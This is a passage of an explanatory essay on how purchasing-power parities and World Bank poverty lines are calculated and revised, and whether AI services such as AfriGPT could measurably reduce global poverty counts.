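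Levine links the occasional purchases to tight budgets. One would expect people to save up questions for a three-cent day if even three cents matters to them. Another possible reason is that people only occasionally have a question the service can answer well. Free access would bring large benefits if budgets are the obstacle, but few if the answers are. Levine is working on a study of how people use AfriGPT, and Africell has agreed to help researchers at Oxford University investigate its economic and social effects.

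In many countries, no such service exists at a price poor people could pay. The Center for Global Development's *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI* estimates that about a billion people have phones without internet access and are cut off from AI. Companies that want to reach them by text message must pay the mobile operators a median price of $5.33 for 100 messages, with prices ranging from $0.08 in Ghana to $44.75 in Pakistan. At the median price, one answer costs more than a whole day of AfriGPT, which Africell can offer cheaply because it owns the network. With a leading AI model, the text messages would account for 98% of the cost of each answer. Surveys of existing users don't measure any consumer surplus these people would get from a cheaper service.

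Asking them now what they would pay wouldn't fully solve the problem. In an experiment in Nigeria, two years of free tailored advice from a digital tool significantly increased what farmers were willing to pay for such advice (Oyinbo, Chamberlin and Maertens, 2026, *Try Before You Buy*). People who have never used a chatbot may likewise name too low a price because they don't yet know what it can do for them.

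## What do purchasing-power parities compare?

ChatGPT Go launched in Nigeria at $4.71 a month, a naira price converted at the market exchange rate, but the international poverty line of $3.00 a day is in PPP dollars. Comparing the two requires knowing how far local prices are below American ones, which PPPs estimate.

PPPs come from the International Comparison Program (ICP), a worldwide price survey that the World Bank coordinates. In its 2021 round, 176 economies collected prices for items on shared lists.

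### From the price of rice to one conversion rate

The global list for household consumption had 636 items in 2021, according to the World Bank's *Regional validation findings* (2025), and each world region added items of its own. The ICP sorts them into about 110 narrow categories, such as rice or motor cars, which it calls basic headings. As the World Bank's *ICP 2021* explains, statisticians then work upwards:

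1. They compare the prices of matched items within each heading. If a kilo of long-grain rice costs $2.00 in a rich country and 900 francs in a poor one, the ratio is 450 francs per dollar. If broken rice costs $2.00 and 400 francs, its ratio is 200. The PPP for rice is the geometric mean of the two ratios, 300 francs per dollar.
2. They average the headings, weighting each by its share of national spending. They do this once with each country's shares and combine the results in a Fisher index.
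3. They adjust the result for each pair of countries so that it agrees with comparisons made through other countries.

A hypothetical example with two broad groups instead of 110 headings shows how the averaging works. The market exchange rate is 500 francs to the dollar.

| | Price in rich country | Price in poor country | Francs per dollar | Share of spending, rich country | Share of spending, poor country |
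|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | $1.00 | 500 francs | 500 | 50% | 70% |
| Services | $1.00 | 125 francs | 125 | 50% | 30% |

- Laspeyres, with the rich country's shares = 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 125 = 312.5
- Paasche, with the poor country's shares = 1 / (0.7/500 + 0.3/125) = 263
- Fisher = √(312.5 × 263) = 287 francs per dollar

When there are more than two countries, converting francs to rupees and then rupees to dollars usually gives a slightly different rate from converting francs to dollars directly. The ICP removes these inconsistencies with the GEKS method, named after the statisticians Gini, Éltető, Köves and Szulc, which averages over every route:

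PPP of country c = [∏ⱼ (F₁ⱼ × Fⱼc)]^(1/M).

F₁ⱼ is the Fisher PPP between the base country and country j, Fⱼc is the Fisher PPP between country j and country c, M is the number of countries, and ∏ means "multiply together for all j". The direct comparison is counted twice, because j can be the base country or country c. If the direct comparison gives 287 francs per dollar and the route through the only other country gives 300, the PPP is (287 × 287 × 300)^(1/3), or about 291. Any two countries' PPP therefore depends a little on which other countries take part.

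### Why services are cheap in poor countries

In the example, goods cost the same in both countries at the market exchange rate, while services in the poor country cost a quarter as much. Traders can ship rice and phones to wherever they sell for more, which tends to even out their prices, but they can't ship haircuts. A barber in Kigali takes about as long to cut hair as a barber in Chicago but earns far less, because wages in Rwanda are low across the economy. Economists call this the Balassa–Samuelson effect, after the two who set it out in 1964. In their account, wages depend on how much workers produce in export industries, where the gap in output per worker between rich and poor countries is much wider than in barbering.

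Market exchange rates therefore understate what people in poor countries can buy. Someone with 500 francs has $1.00 at the market rate but 1.74 PPP dollars (500 divided by 287). Price levels for 2005 in Deaton and Dupriez (2011), *Purchasing Power Parity Exchange Rates for the Global Poor*, imply that consumer prices were about 32% of the American level in Ethiopia, 35% in India, 42% in Rwanda and 84% in Gabon. Price levels are only loosely related to poverty. Many of the African countries in the paper's data were poorer than India, but only Ethiopia had lower prices.

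Because a PPP compares two places, it can change when prices move in only one of them. Suppose AI halves the price of services in the rich country while nothing changes in the poor one. With the same spending shares, the Fisher PPP rises from 287 to 380 francs per dollar, and the value of 500 francs falls from 1.74 to 1.32 PPP dollars, even though they still buy as much in the poor country as before. The new rate is correct, since a dollar now buys more in the rich country. But a fall in someone's PPP income relative to Americans' is not evidence that they have become worse off, which only price changes in their own country can show.

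### Whose spending sets the weights?

The ICP weights its headings by national spending, so richer households count for more, as they do in an official consumer price index. Suppose a poor person in the example spends 90% of their budget on goods and 10% on services. Using those shares for the poor country raises the Fisher PPP from 287 to 347 francs per dollar. The person's 500 francs are then worth 1.44 PPP dollars instead of 1.74, because they buy few of the cheap services that lower the national PPP.

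Deaton and Dupriez calculated PPPs with the spending shares of households near the poverty line. They combined ICP prices for 102 headings with household surveys from 62 developing countries. To find the households near the line, they had to convert the line into each local currency, which required the PPPs they were trying to calculate. They started with approximate PPPs, found the households near the converted line, recalculated the PPPs from those households' spending, and repeated this until the PPPs stopped changing. They left out rich countries because nobody in the United States lives at that line, so there is no American spending pattern to use.

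Deaton and Dupriez found that reweighting typically moved a country's price level, relative to India's, by only about 4–5%. Pakistan's PPP rose by less than 1%, while Bangladesh's fell by about 3% and Vietnam's by about 7%. Taking spending shares from national accounts instead of household surveys had about as large an effect. In Chad, the shares in the two sources had a correlation of only 0.09.

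Poor people do buy different things from the national average, but they differ from it in much the same way in every poor country. For two countries and two goods, food and everything else, the effect of reweighting is approximately

ln(poor-weighted PPP / national PPP) = −0.15 × ln√(z₁z₂ / y₁y₂) × ln(r₂/r₁).

Here z is the poverty line in each country, y is average spending (adjusted for inequality), r is the price of food relative to other things, and −0.15 is a typical estimate of how the food share changes with income. If the poverty line is half of average spending in both countries and food's relative price is 50% higher in the second, reweighting raises the second country's PPP by about 4%. If food's relative price is the same in both, reweighting has no effect.

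This result is reassuring for comparisons among poor countries, but much less so for comparisons with the United States, where average spending is many times the poverty line and relative prices are very different. It also reflects the price patterns of 2005. If AI made services for better-off people cheap in India but not in Chad, relative prices in the two countries would diverge, and the choice of weights would matter more.

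Deaton and Dupriez counted far fewer poor people than the World Bank did, mainly because they averaged national poverty lines differently. The Bank's global poverty count rose by almost half a billion people when it adopted the 2005 PPPs, and Deaton (2010), in *Price Indexes, Inequality, and the Measurement of World Poverty*, likewise argues that the new ICP prices had little to do with the increase.

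### Items and prices that don't match

Reweighting changes how much each price counts but not the prices themselves. Deaton and Dupriez used national average prices, which may differ from what poor people pay. Some countries in the 2005 round collected prices only in towns, where things generally cost more. The Asian Development Bank tried collecting prices in shops that poor people were thought to use, but it relied on expert panels to choose the shops and products. Household surveys record what poor families paid, but usually not the quality of what they bought.

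The ICP also has to choose between items that are comparable and items that are typical. A precisely specified brand of parboiled rice is easy to match across countries, but in some of them hardly anyone buys it. Statisticians have no spending data below the level of the basic heading, so they use judgment to mark the most important items in their country. One version of the method gives these items three times the weight of the others. An item can also be missing from a country. Deaton and Dupriez had no price for pork in Bangladesh, so they estimated one from the country's general price level and pork's relative price elsewhere. They gave pork zero weight in Bangladeshi spending.

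The list seems to lean towards products that poor people are less likely to buy. According to the World Bank's *Planning for the ICP 2024 cycle* (2023), only 11% of the items classified by brand in 2021 were "brandless", which includes supermarket labels and little-known makes. Specific named brands made up 25%, and the rest were brands well known within each country. These figures exclude food sold loose. If the price gap between the cheapest versions and better-known brands is wider in some countries than in others, PPPs will miss part of that difference.

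Some services are hard to compare on any list. Few similar homes are rented in villages where nearly everyone owns their house, and Deaton and Dupriez eventually left rent out. Most regions compare government services by what public employees earn, adjusted for productivity using capital per worker in the whole economy. Like the national accounts, this comparison would miss an AI tutor's benefit to pupils in state schools. The omission affects GDP comparisons more than poverty counts, which use PPPs for household consumption.

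### The formula matters most between rich and poor countries

When relative prices differ between countries, reasonable formulas give different PPPs. Deaton and Dupriez put this uncertainty at about 8–10% for a typical poor country compared with India. By contrast, the error from surveying a sample of households was mostly well below 1%.

Comparisons with the United States are more sensitive to the choice of formula. Deaton and Dupriez used their preferred set of national poverty lines to calculate a global line of 485 to 495 Indian rupees a month, depending on the formula. Converted to dollars, the line ranged from $0.92 a day with the Fisher formula to $1.19 with a method that estimates price levels by regression. Nearly all of that spread came from comparing Indian prices with American ones, a comparison that isn't needed to decide who is poor in India.

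Some formulas also systematically make poor countries look richer. One older approach values every country's consumption at a single set of world prices, weighted toward large economies. Haircuts and bus rides are expensive at those prices, so a country where people buy many cheap services appears to consume a lot. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect. The two-country example shows the same tendency: 500 francs are worth 1.90 PPP dollars if one values the poor country's purchases at the rich country's prices, but 1.60 if one uses the Laspeyres PPP. The ICP uses GEKS partly to avoid this effect, but with GEKS a country's real spending on categories such as food and housing does not add up exactly to its real total.

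### Testing PPPs with food budgets

Economists had used the food-share test on inflation figures, and it can also check PPPs without relying on the ICP's basket. Almås (2012) applied the test across countries instead of over time in *International Income Inequality*.

Suppose food's share of a family's budget falls by 0.15 percentage points for each 1% rise in income. If that share is 3 percentage points higher in one country than among families elsewhere with the same PPP income, and neither family size nor relative food prices explain the difference, real income in that country is about 18% lower than measured.

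Almås found a large and systematic bias in the Penn World Table, a widely used database of national incomes. The poorer the country, the more the database tended to overstate its income, so the gap between rich and poor countries was wider than it appeared.

That bias may be a different size in the PPPs behind today's poverty counts. Deaton and Dupriez point out that the Penn World Table used the world-prices approach, which overstates consumption in the poorest countries by construction. The test also assumes that people in every country have the same tastes. The same pattern would appear with no error in the PPPs if farm labourers needed more calories than office workers, or if a culture spent heavily on shared meals. An overstatement common to all poor countries would also partly cancel out in a poverty count, because the international poverty line comes from poor countries' own lines,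 converted with the same PPPs.

### A subscription at a world price

Services are usually cheap in poor countries, but many digital services are an exception. An AI company can serve a customer in Freetown from a data centre in Virginia, so low local wages do little to reduce its costs. Unless the company charges less in Freetown, a subscription costs the same there as in the United States at the market exchange rate.

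Consider a country where prices average 40% of the American level. A person at the international poverty line consumes about 90 PPP dollars a month, but that is only $36 at the market exchange rate. To convert a market price into PPP dollars, one divides it by 0.40:

| | Price at the market exchange rate | Price in PPP dollars | Share of monthly budget at the poverty line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI subscription at the American price | $20.00 a month | 50 | 56% |
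| ChatGPT Go at its Nigerian launch price | $4.71 a month | 12 | 13% |
| AfriGPT, unlimited text messages | $0.44 a month | 1.1 | 1.2% |
| Typical entry-level phone in sub-Saharan Africa, 2024 | $39.00 once | 98 | 108% |

Updating the poverty line for American inflation since 2021 lowers each share by about a sixth, so the $20 subscription would take roughly 47% of the budget. For a household in the poorest fifth of Americans, the same subscription takes about 0.6% of monthly spending.

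PPP incomes therefore make AI look much more affordable to the world's poorest than it is. Dividing a $20 price by a budget of 90 PPP dollars gives 22%, less than half the true share. The 90 PPP dollars are a fair measure of what the person can buy in general, but the figure is higher because local services are cheap, and that doesn't help the person pay a bill set in American dollars.

Adding the subscription to the ICP's basket would hardly change this. Suppose the rich country in the earlier example spends 0.1% of its budget on AI subscriptions and the poor country spends nothing on them. Including them at the market rate of 500 francs per dollar would raise the Fisher PPP by about 0.03%. A free chatbot could not enter the calculation.

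### What the next price round will collect

The current PPPs use prices from 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Statisticians can update a PPP by multiplying it by the rise in local consumer prices and dividing by the rise in American ones. If local prices have risen by 40% and American prices by 20%, the PPP rises by about 17%. The updated PPP carries over any error in either country's price index, including a failure to account for new or better products.

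The ICP's next round is for 2024, with price collection due to run through 2025. The ICP planned to settle the household list in November 2023, apart from a separate update for fast-changing technology. The list grew from 636 items to 708, but the ICP added only items that at least two regions were already pricing. It is unlikely that a paid chatbot was added, since few people outside rich countries were paying for one in 2023. The World Bank's presentations on the new list do not mention AI subscriptions.

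The World Bank's *ICP classification and COICOP 2018* (2024) lists a Netflix subscription among the ICP's products, which sets a precedent for including an AI subscription. An AI subscription would be just as easy to match because the product is nearly identical everywhere, but it would be very untypical of what people buy in Sierra Leone. Mobile data matters more to poor households and is harder to price. In October 2025, with price collection well under way, the World Bank was still asking regional agencies how to price prepaid and monthly internet packages, and how to treat bundles of television, phone and internet.

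The results are due in early 2027, and statisticians from former Soviet countries met to discuss preliminary figures for their region in June 2026, according to CIS-Stat (2026). The results will include revised PPPs for 2021, new ones for 2024 and extrapolations for 2025 and 2026, according to the World Bank's *Meeting of the International Comparison Program (ICP) Inter-Agency Coordination Group (IACG)* (2025). The Bank expects 54 African economies to take part, including Eritrea and Libya, which would reduce the need to estimate PPPs for missing countries from their GDP, trade and age structure. It also warns that a funding shortage threatens both the 2024 round and the future of the programme.

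Even if the new PPPs are published on schedule, they will reflect older, lower phone prices. Most of the rise in memory prices came in 2026, after price collection was due to end, so any effect on the 2026 extrapolations will have to come through national price indices.

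## Why do global poverty counts change when the lives of the poor do not?

After each new round of PPPs, the World Bank recalculates the international poverty line and recounts the world's poor back to 1990. The June 2025 revision raised its count for 2022 from 713 million people to 838 million. The extra 125 million came from changes to the line, the PPPs and the household surveys, not from anyone becoming poorer. Some of these changes raised the count and others lowered it.

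### From national lines to one international line

Governments of low-income countries typically set a poverty line by working out what a basic diet costs, using foods that people there eat, and adding an allowance for other necessities. The Bank turns these national lines into a single one, in steps that Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains:

1. It expresses each national line in PPP dollars. Many countries have several lines, for different regions or family sizes, so the Bank works backwards from the official poverty rate. Ethiopia's rate was 23.5% in 2015, and 23.5% of Ethiopians consumed $2.59 a day or less, so Ethiopia's line counts as $2.59.
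2. It keeps the lines of countries that were low-income when they set them. In 2025 there were 23.
3. It takes the median. This was $3.04, the line of Burkina Faso.
4. It rounds to the nearest ten cents, which gives $3.00.

Even rounding the poverty line from $3.04 a day down to $3.00 took about 18 million people out of the count. In 2024 about 545 million people lived on less than $2.40 a day and 817 million on less than $3.00, so each cent added to the line adds roughly 4.5 million people.

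To count the poor in a particular country, the Bank converts the line back into local currency. Before rounding, the line in country c is

local line = PPP_c × median of (Lₖ / PPPₖ),

where Lₖ is the national line of low-income country k in its own currency. American prices affect every PPP, so they largely cancel out. Suppose AI made American services so cheap that the PPP of every poor country rose by 10%. The dollar line would fall by about 9%, but the line in rupees or francs would be the same as before. The count depends on how prices in poor countries compare with one another, and on the national lines.

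According to Reddy and Lahoti's *$1.90 a Day* (2016), economists first tried to build a global poverty line in the 1970s, using the 45th percentile of India's income distribution as the baseline. The dollar-a-day line followed in 1990, after researchers found that the national poverty lines of six very poor countries were all worth about $1 a day in 1985 prices.

| Adopted | Line per day | PPP round | Effect on the global count |
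|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | About $1 | 1985 | First count |
| 2001 | $1.08 | 1993 | |
| 2009 | $1.25 | 2005 | Up by about 400 million |
| 2015 | $1.90 | 2011 | |
| 2022 | $2.15 | 2017 | Down by about 15 million |
| 2025 | $3.00 | 2021 | Up by 125 million, including new survey data |

The 2022 figure comes from *Assessing the Impact of the 2017 PPPs on the International Poverty Line* (Tetteh-Baah, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2022). New data for India more than offset that fall, so the published count for 2018 rose from 659 to 674 million (World Bank, 2022).

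The global poverty line is an average of some countries' national lines, so the choice of countries can also move it. Deaton blamed this for the 2009 jump. India had become too well off to stay in the group, and its national line was very low. Leaving it out raised the average, so India's economic growth increased the measured number of poor people in the world.

### Taking the June 2025 revision apart

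American inflation alone would have raised the line from $2.15 to $2.38. The new PPPs would have brought it to $2.46, or $2.50 after rounding. Most of the remaining 50 cents of the increase to $3.00 came from higher national lines. Mali's rose from $1.95 in 2017 dollars to $3.41 in 2021 dollars, Togo's from $2.17 to $3.51, and Burkina Faso's from $2.16 to $3.04.

According to the World Bank, these countries' national poverty lines rose because of better household surveys, not because the countries had adopted a more generous definition of poverty. Most of them are in West Africa, where statisticians had started to use surveys that record more of what people consume, such as meals eaten away from home. The lines include an allowance for non-food needs that depends on recorded household spending, so they rose when the surveys recorded more.

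This is a good argument for a country like Mali. If a better survey finds 30% more consumption and the government raises the line by 30%, the same families count as poor as before. The argument is weaker for a country that still uses an old survey. There, the higher line is applied to consumption records that are as incomplete as before, so some families fall below it only because of the mismatch. Sub-Saharan Africa's count rose by 111 million in the revision, and this mismatch may explain an unknown part of the increase.

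The effect on the number of poor people is easiest to see in the figures for 2024:

| | Line | People below it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the revision | $2.15 in 2017 prices | 692 million |
| New PPPs and surveys, line raised only for inflation | $2.38 in 2021 prices | About 540 million |
| New PPPs and surveys, new line | $3.00 in 2021 prices | 817 million |

If the poverty line had kept the same purchasing power, the new data would have cut the count by about 150 million. A person at the top of the world's poorest tenth consumes 16% more in real terms in the new data than in the old, partly because of the new Indian survey and partly because the 2021 PPPs show lower living costs in low-income countries. Raising the line added about 277 million people to the count.

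The regions moved in different directions. The World Bank (2025) gives these figures for 2022:

| Region | Before (million) | After (million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 448.0 | 558.8 | +110.8 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 20.3 | 54.0 | +33.7 |
| South Asia | 186.2 | 141.5 | −44.7 |
| Rest of the world | 58.2 | 83.8 | +25.6 |
| World | 712.8 | 838.0 | +125.2 |

Michail Moatsos, an economic historian at Maastricht University, gives a larger total in *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (The India Forum, 2025), where he writes that the revision added 200 million people. He does not show how he gets that number. For India's part in the revision, he cites the Bank's background paper, *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* (Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025). India's new consumption data removed 125 million people from the count, and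 the new PPPs and line put 48 million back, a net fall of 77 million. If the world total rose by 125 million while India's fell by 77 million, the count outside India rose by 202 million, which fits Moatsos's figure.

So the correct figure is 125 million for the change in the world total and about 200 million for the change outside India. According to *India's Poverty Story Transformed* (2025), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, the new line would have added 226 million people without India's data revision. That puts the effect of the Indian data at 101 million instead of 125 million. The estimated effect of each change depends on which is applied first, because the number of people whom better data lift over a line depends on where the line is.

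### One country, one year, three poverty rates

The World Bank has published very different poverty rates for India in 2011. Moatsos lists three and attributes the differences to which round of purchasing power parities (PPPs) the Bank used. He points out that "the on-the-ground experience of the poor did not rise or fall" with the Bank's choice of PPPs.

| Line | PPP round | How the survey asked about consumption | Poor in India, 2011 |
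|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 | 2011 | Past 30 days (probably) | 22.83% |
| $2.15 | 2017 | Mixed periods | 16.22% |
| $3.00 | 2021 | Mixed periods | 27.12% |

He is right that nothing happened to poor Indians to cause these changes, but the PPPs are not the whole explanation. Until 2025, the Bank's Indian figures came from questions about consumption over the past 30 days. The 16.22% figure comes from the same year's survey, but from questions that cover different periods for different items, and people report more consumption when asked this way. The change in questions therefore probably explains much of the fall from 22.83% to 16.22%.

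The rise from 16.22% to 27.12% is a cleaner example, since both figures use the same answers from the same households. The new line and PPPs alone added 10.9 percentage points, or roughly 136 million people. The same change raised India's 2022–23 rate by much less, from 2.3% to 5.25%, or about 42 million people, because by then far fewer Indians lived between the old line and the new one. How much a revision adds depends on how many people are just above the old line. This is also why the new line raised the global poverty rate by 6 percentage points for 1990, but the revision as a whole raised it by only 1.5 points for 2022.

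### India's new survey

India's National Sample Survey used to ask households what they had consumed over the past 30 days. People forget small purchases over a month, so this method tends to miss some. A second method, called the mixed method, asks about the past 7 days for perishable food, the past 365 days for five kinds of infrequent purchase, and the past 30 days for everything else. The 2011–12 survey used both methods, but the 2022–23 survey, the first in over a decade, used only the mixed one.

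The World Bank therefore switched its 2011–12 figure to the mixed method, adjusted for differences in living costs within India, and revised earlier years to match. At the $3.00 line, Indian poverty fell from 27.1% in 2011–12 to 5.25% in 2022–23. A later estimate, which Outlook India's *World Bank* (2026) reports, puts it at 2.6% in 2023. (The headline of that article says that 496 million Indians escaped poverty. This must refer to a higher line, because 27.1% of Indians in 2011 was only about 340 million people.)

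Critics accept that the Bank dealt with the recall periods, but the 2022–23 survey also had a different questionnaire, sample design and number of visits to each household. No survey tested the old and new versions of these side by side. The economist Himanshu argues in *What Lies Behind the World Bank's Estimates of Low Poverty and Inequality* (The India Forum) that the results are not comparable with those of earlier surveys, and says independent assessments have been unanimous on this. If the new design gets people to report more of what they consume, part of the measured fall in poverty is due to better reporting.

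India's 1999–2000 survey prompted a similar argument, which Atkin and colleagues avoided by looking at the mix of foods instead of total spending. Economists could try the same with the new survey, provided the redesign did not change the mix of foods people report.

The India Forum's *The Great Indian Poverty Debate* describes a broad consensus that poverty in India has fallen since 2011–12, but wide disagreement about how much. The Center for Global Development's *India Has Reduced Poverty. The Question Is* reaches a similar view, noting that other data show a smaller fall than the Bank's 90%. Even the economist Arvind Panagariya, who supports the official account, co-authored a paper with a wide range of estimates. It puts the number of Indians who left poverty between 234 million and 421 million, depending on the poverty line and method, according to Business Today's *India's extreme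 poverty fell to 2.3% from 21.9% in 12 years* (2026).

The Bank's standard advice is to judge a single country by its own national poverty line, but this is little help for India, which has not updated its official line.

### Is the line the same standard everywhere?

The philosopher Thomas Pogge and the economist Sanjay Reddy made the best-known case against the dollar-a-day method in *How Not to Count the Poor*. They argue that the line is not based on what a person needs, so nobody can say what someone living on it can do or eat. They think PPPs make this worse because cheap services lower the number of rupees counted as equal to a dollar without making rice any cheaper. They would instead define basic capabilities, such as being adequately nourished, and have each country calculate the cost of achieving them.

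Martin Ravallion, who helped create the dollar-a-day line at the World Bank, replied that the national lines behind it already come from the cost of food and other necessities. The international line was deliberately low, so that anyone below it would count as poor by the standards of the poorest countries. He also thought a global count should treat people with the same real consumption alike. If each country used its own line, someone could count as poor in one country while a person with the same standard of living in another country did not.

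Ravallion has the better case on the choice of basket, since Deaton and Dupriez found that using poor households' spending shares to calculate PPPs changed them only slightly among poor countries. But his defence assumes that the poverty line represents roughly the same level of real consumption over time. That is harder to believe when the estimated share of Indians who were poor in the same year rose from 16% to 27% without explanation.

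Moatsos points out that national poverty lines are not strictly comparable, because statistical offices choose different calorie targets and make different allowances for family size. The standard deviation of the 23 lines behind the $3.00 figure is more than half their average. They also cluster around $2.00 and $3.40. The median falls between these clusters, where there are few lines, so a few countries' decisions could change it a lot. However, Foster and colleagues found that other ways of averaging the lines gave similar results.

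Moatsos also tested the method on the European Union, where researchers at the European Commission have priced comparable necessities in every member state. He replaced the national poverty lines based on those prices with their median, $21.82 a day. The number of people counted as poor fell by 82% in Finland and 53% in Belgium, and rose by 56% in Romania. National poverty rates changed by almost 7 percentage points on average, compared with an average rate of 15%. This is good evidence that one PPP amount can buy very different amounts of basic necessities in different countries. The errors could be larger or smaller in poor countries, where households spend a larger share of their budgets on food and a smaller share on housing and heating.

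### Pricing basic needs instead

The economic historian Robert Allen showed how to build a comparable line without PPPs in *Absolute Poverty* (2017). He calculates the cheapest diet that meets a fixed set of nutritional requirements at local prices. In mathematical terms, one chooses the quantities q of each food to

minimise Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ, subject to Σᵢ aₖᵢqᵢ ≥ bₖ for every nutrient k,

where pᵢ is the price of food i, aₖᵢ is how much of nutrient k it contains, and bₖ is the daily requirement. Allen then adds the cost of housing, fuel, clothing and other necessities, with more for cold climates.

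Suppose there are only two foods. Maize costs $0.30 a kilo and contains 3,500 calories and 90 grams of protein. Beans cost $0.60 a kilo and contain 3,400 calories and 220 grams of protein. A person who needs 2,100 calories and 70 grams of protein a day can get them most cheaply from 0.48 kilos of maize and 0.12 kilos of beans, for about 22 cents. If the price of maize doubles, the cheapest diet costs 36 cents, or 67% more, even if phones and haircuts become cheaper.

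Allen found much more poverty than the World Bank did, especially in Asia. His poverty line has the advantages of meaning the same thing everywhere and adapting to local prices, since people can get their protein from beans in one country and fish in another.

The usual objection is that nobody eats the cheapest diet. The calculated diet tends to contain very few foods, and requiring one more vitamin can raise its cost noticeably. Poor people also spend money on taste and variety, so a family with exactly enough for Allen's diet would probably be undernourished. The housing allowance is as hard to set here as in PPPs. These problems affect the level of the line more than comparisons, as long as researchers make the same choices everywhere. But the line depends on a handful of food prices, so it is very sensitive to errors in them.

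### When food gets dearer than everything else

A basic-needs line and the World Bank's line can diverge over time even if they start at the same level. Between PPP rounds, the Bank adjusts for inflation with consumer price indices, which mostly track the prices of what consumers as a whole buy. A basic-needs line tracks the prices of necessities, mainly food.

Suppose food makes up 40% of a country's consumer price index and 75% of a basic-needs basket. AI reduces non-food prices by 10%, and food prices stay the same.

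| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Line adjusted with the consumer price index | 100 francs | 94 francs |
| Basic-needs line | 100 francs | 97.5 francs |
| A poor family's budget per person | 95 francs | 95 francs |

This family leaves poverty by the Bank's method but remains poor, though slightly less so, by the basic-needs method. Its money buys about 2.6% more of the basic-needs basket than before, whereas its gain measured with the consumer price index is 6.4%. When food becomes cheaper relative to other goods, the Bank's method instead understates the fall in poverty.

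The same thing happens between countries. Two countries can have the same PPP even though food is more expensive relative to other goods in one of them. A person on $3.00 a day can buy less food there. A basic-needs line is higher in that country, so more people count as poor.

*Capitalist Reforms and Extreme Poverty in China* (Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel, 2023) compares the World Bank's estimate that 88% of Chinese people were extremely poor in 1981 with the share who could not afford basic necessities, which averaged 5.6% from 1981 to 1990. By the paper's account, the state kept food and housing so cheap that people with very low incomes could afford them. Market reforms then raised the price of necessities, and the share of people who could not afford them reached 68% in the 1990s before falling again. Sullivan and Hickel use evidence like this to argue that the usual account of falling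 global poverty is misleading.

Critics reply that official prices in a planned economy do not show what people could buy. If the state sells grain cheaply but rations it, official prices make the basket look affordable to people who could not get all of it. When rationing ends, poverty then appears to rise suddenly. Sullivan and his co-authors point to China's good record on other social indicators in the 1980s, which suggests that the Bank's 88% overstates how badly off people were. But a rise in poverty from about 6% to 68% should have caused widespread malnutrition, yet child stunting fell during the 1990s. So the basic-needs series is probably more reliable as evidence that necessities were cheap in the 1980s than as evidence that poverty rose sharply afterward.

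Defenders of the Bank's series also note that the share of people in poverty has fallen since 1990 at a range of poverty lines, as Our World in Data shows. This answers the charge that the fall depends on using a very low line. But it doesn't address Hickel and Sullivan's main complaint, because all those lines use the same PPPs and consumer price indices, so an error in those would affect every line.

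### What the Atkinson Commission asked for

The World Bank set up a Commission on Global Poverty under the British economist Anthony Atkinson, which made 21 recommendations in 2016. The Bank now publishes several other measures of the kind the commission proposed, including a societal poverty line that rises with a country's income and a multidimensional measure that also covers factors such as schooling, water and electricity.

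The Bank did not follow the advice that bears most directly on the revisions:

- **Leave the line alone until 2030.** The Bank has changed it twice since. Freezing the line would have prevented the jumps of 2022 and 2025, but it would also have kept any errors in the older PPPs. If those had made living costs in Nigeria look too low compared with India's, the count would have gone on understating Nigerian poverty.
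- **Publish the total margin of error.** This would cover errors in surveys, prices and population figures together. The Bank agreed that it was important but declined to do it in the foreseeable future.
- **Publish a basic-needs estimate alongside the main count.** The Bank refused on the ground that it would be "paternalistic and disrespectful" to tell countries how to measure poverty.

Moatsos answers that the international line already overrides what countries say about their own poverty, because it often gives a very different rate from the national line. That seems a fair reply. A supplementary figure would not require any government to change its methods, and many already price basic needs to set their own lines.

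In August 2026, three World Bank economists defended a very low line in *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed*. They concede that any poverty line is somewhat arbitrary and do not insist on exactly $3.00. Their concern is whom a line draws attention to. Some scholars have proposed adding a line of $30 or more a day, and the economists point out that the people just below that line would include large shares of Slovaks and Hungarians. This is a strong reason to keep a low line, but it applies equally well to a low line based on the price of necessities.

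### How large a gain would show up in the count?

According to the World Bank's *Poverty*, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, an average of 41 million a year. The World Bank (2026) estimated in September that 824 million people were poor in 2024, which implies a much slower fall of about 7 million a year since then. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are projections rather than survey results.

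Ordinary updates often change the count by more than that. The estimate for 2024 was 817 million in June 2025. It had risen to 847 million by March 2026, partly because the World Bank revised poverty rates in sub-Saharan Africa, and it fell to 824 million in September, mainly because a new survey for South Asia replaced an extrapolation.

| | Change in the count |
|---|---|
| New line and 2005 PPPs | +400 million |
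| June 2025 revision | +125 million |
| Updates to the 2024 figure, June 2025 to March 2026 | +30 million |
| Update to the 2024 figure, September 2026 | −22.5 million |
| Rounding $3.04 to $3.00 | About −18 million |
| Average yearly change, 1990 to 2026 | −41 million |
| Projected yearly change, 2024 to 2026 | About −7 million |

Comparing the 125 million directly with one year's progress would be unfair, because the Bank recalculates earlier years whenever it changes the line. The trend within a single edition of the data is therefore more reliable than a comparison between editions. Even so, the 2025 revision raised the estimated number of people who escaped extreme poverty between 1990 and 2022 from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion. The smaller updates are a bigger problem for measuring AI's effects, because they often change recent years but not older ones.

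The number of people living on between $2.40 and $3.00 a day implies that a 1% rise in the consumption of everyone near the poverty line would lift about 14 million people over it. Consumption would have to rise by about 1.7%, or 5 cents a day, to change the poverty count as much as the September 2026 update did, and by about 9%, or 27 cents a day, to change it as much as the June 2025 revision did.

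Those figures hold only if everyone near the line benefits. If only one person in ten uses a new technology, each user's consumption would have to rise by roughly 17% to match even the September update's effect on the count. A farming app that raised the consumption of a million very poor people by 50% would be a remarkable success, but it could reduce the count by at most a million, less than a twentieth of the change from that update.

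A steady gain from AI would eventually show up in the poverty count. Over the past decade, consumption among the world's poorest tenth has grown 0.1% a year. If AI added one percentage point a year to consumption growth for everyone near the line, its effect on the count would exceed that of the September update within two years and reach about 70 million people in five. Free advice that neither raised consumption nor lowered prices would not change the count.

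## Can surveys and field trials show the gains directly?

The World Bank bases its poverty figures for 2025 and 2026 on forecasts of economic growth rather than interviews with poor people. If AI began to help the world's poorest in those two years, the figures would reflect the gain only as far as it raised GDP. Household surveys and randomised trials collect data directly from people, but survey results arrive late and few of the trials have included the very poor.

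### How the World Bank fills in recent years

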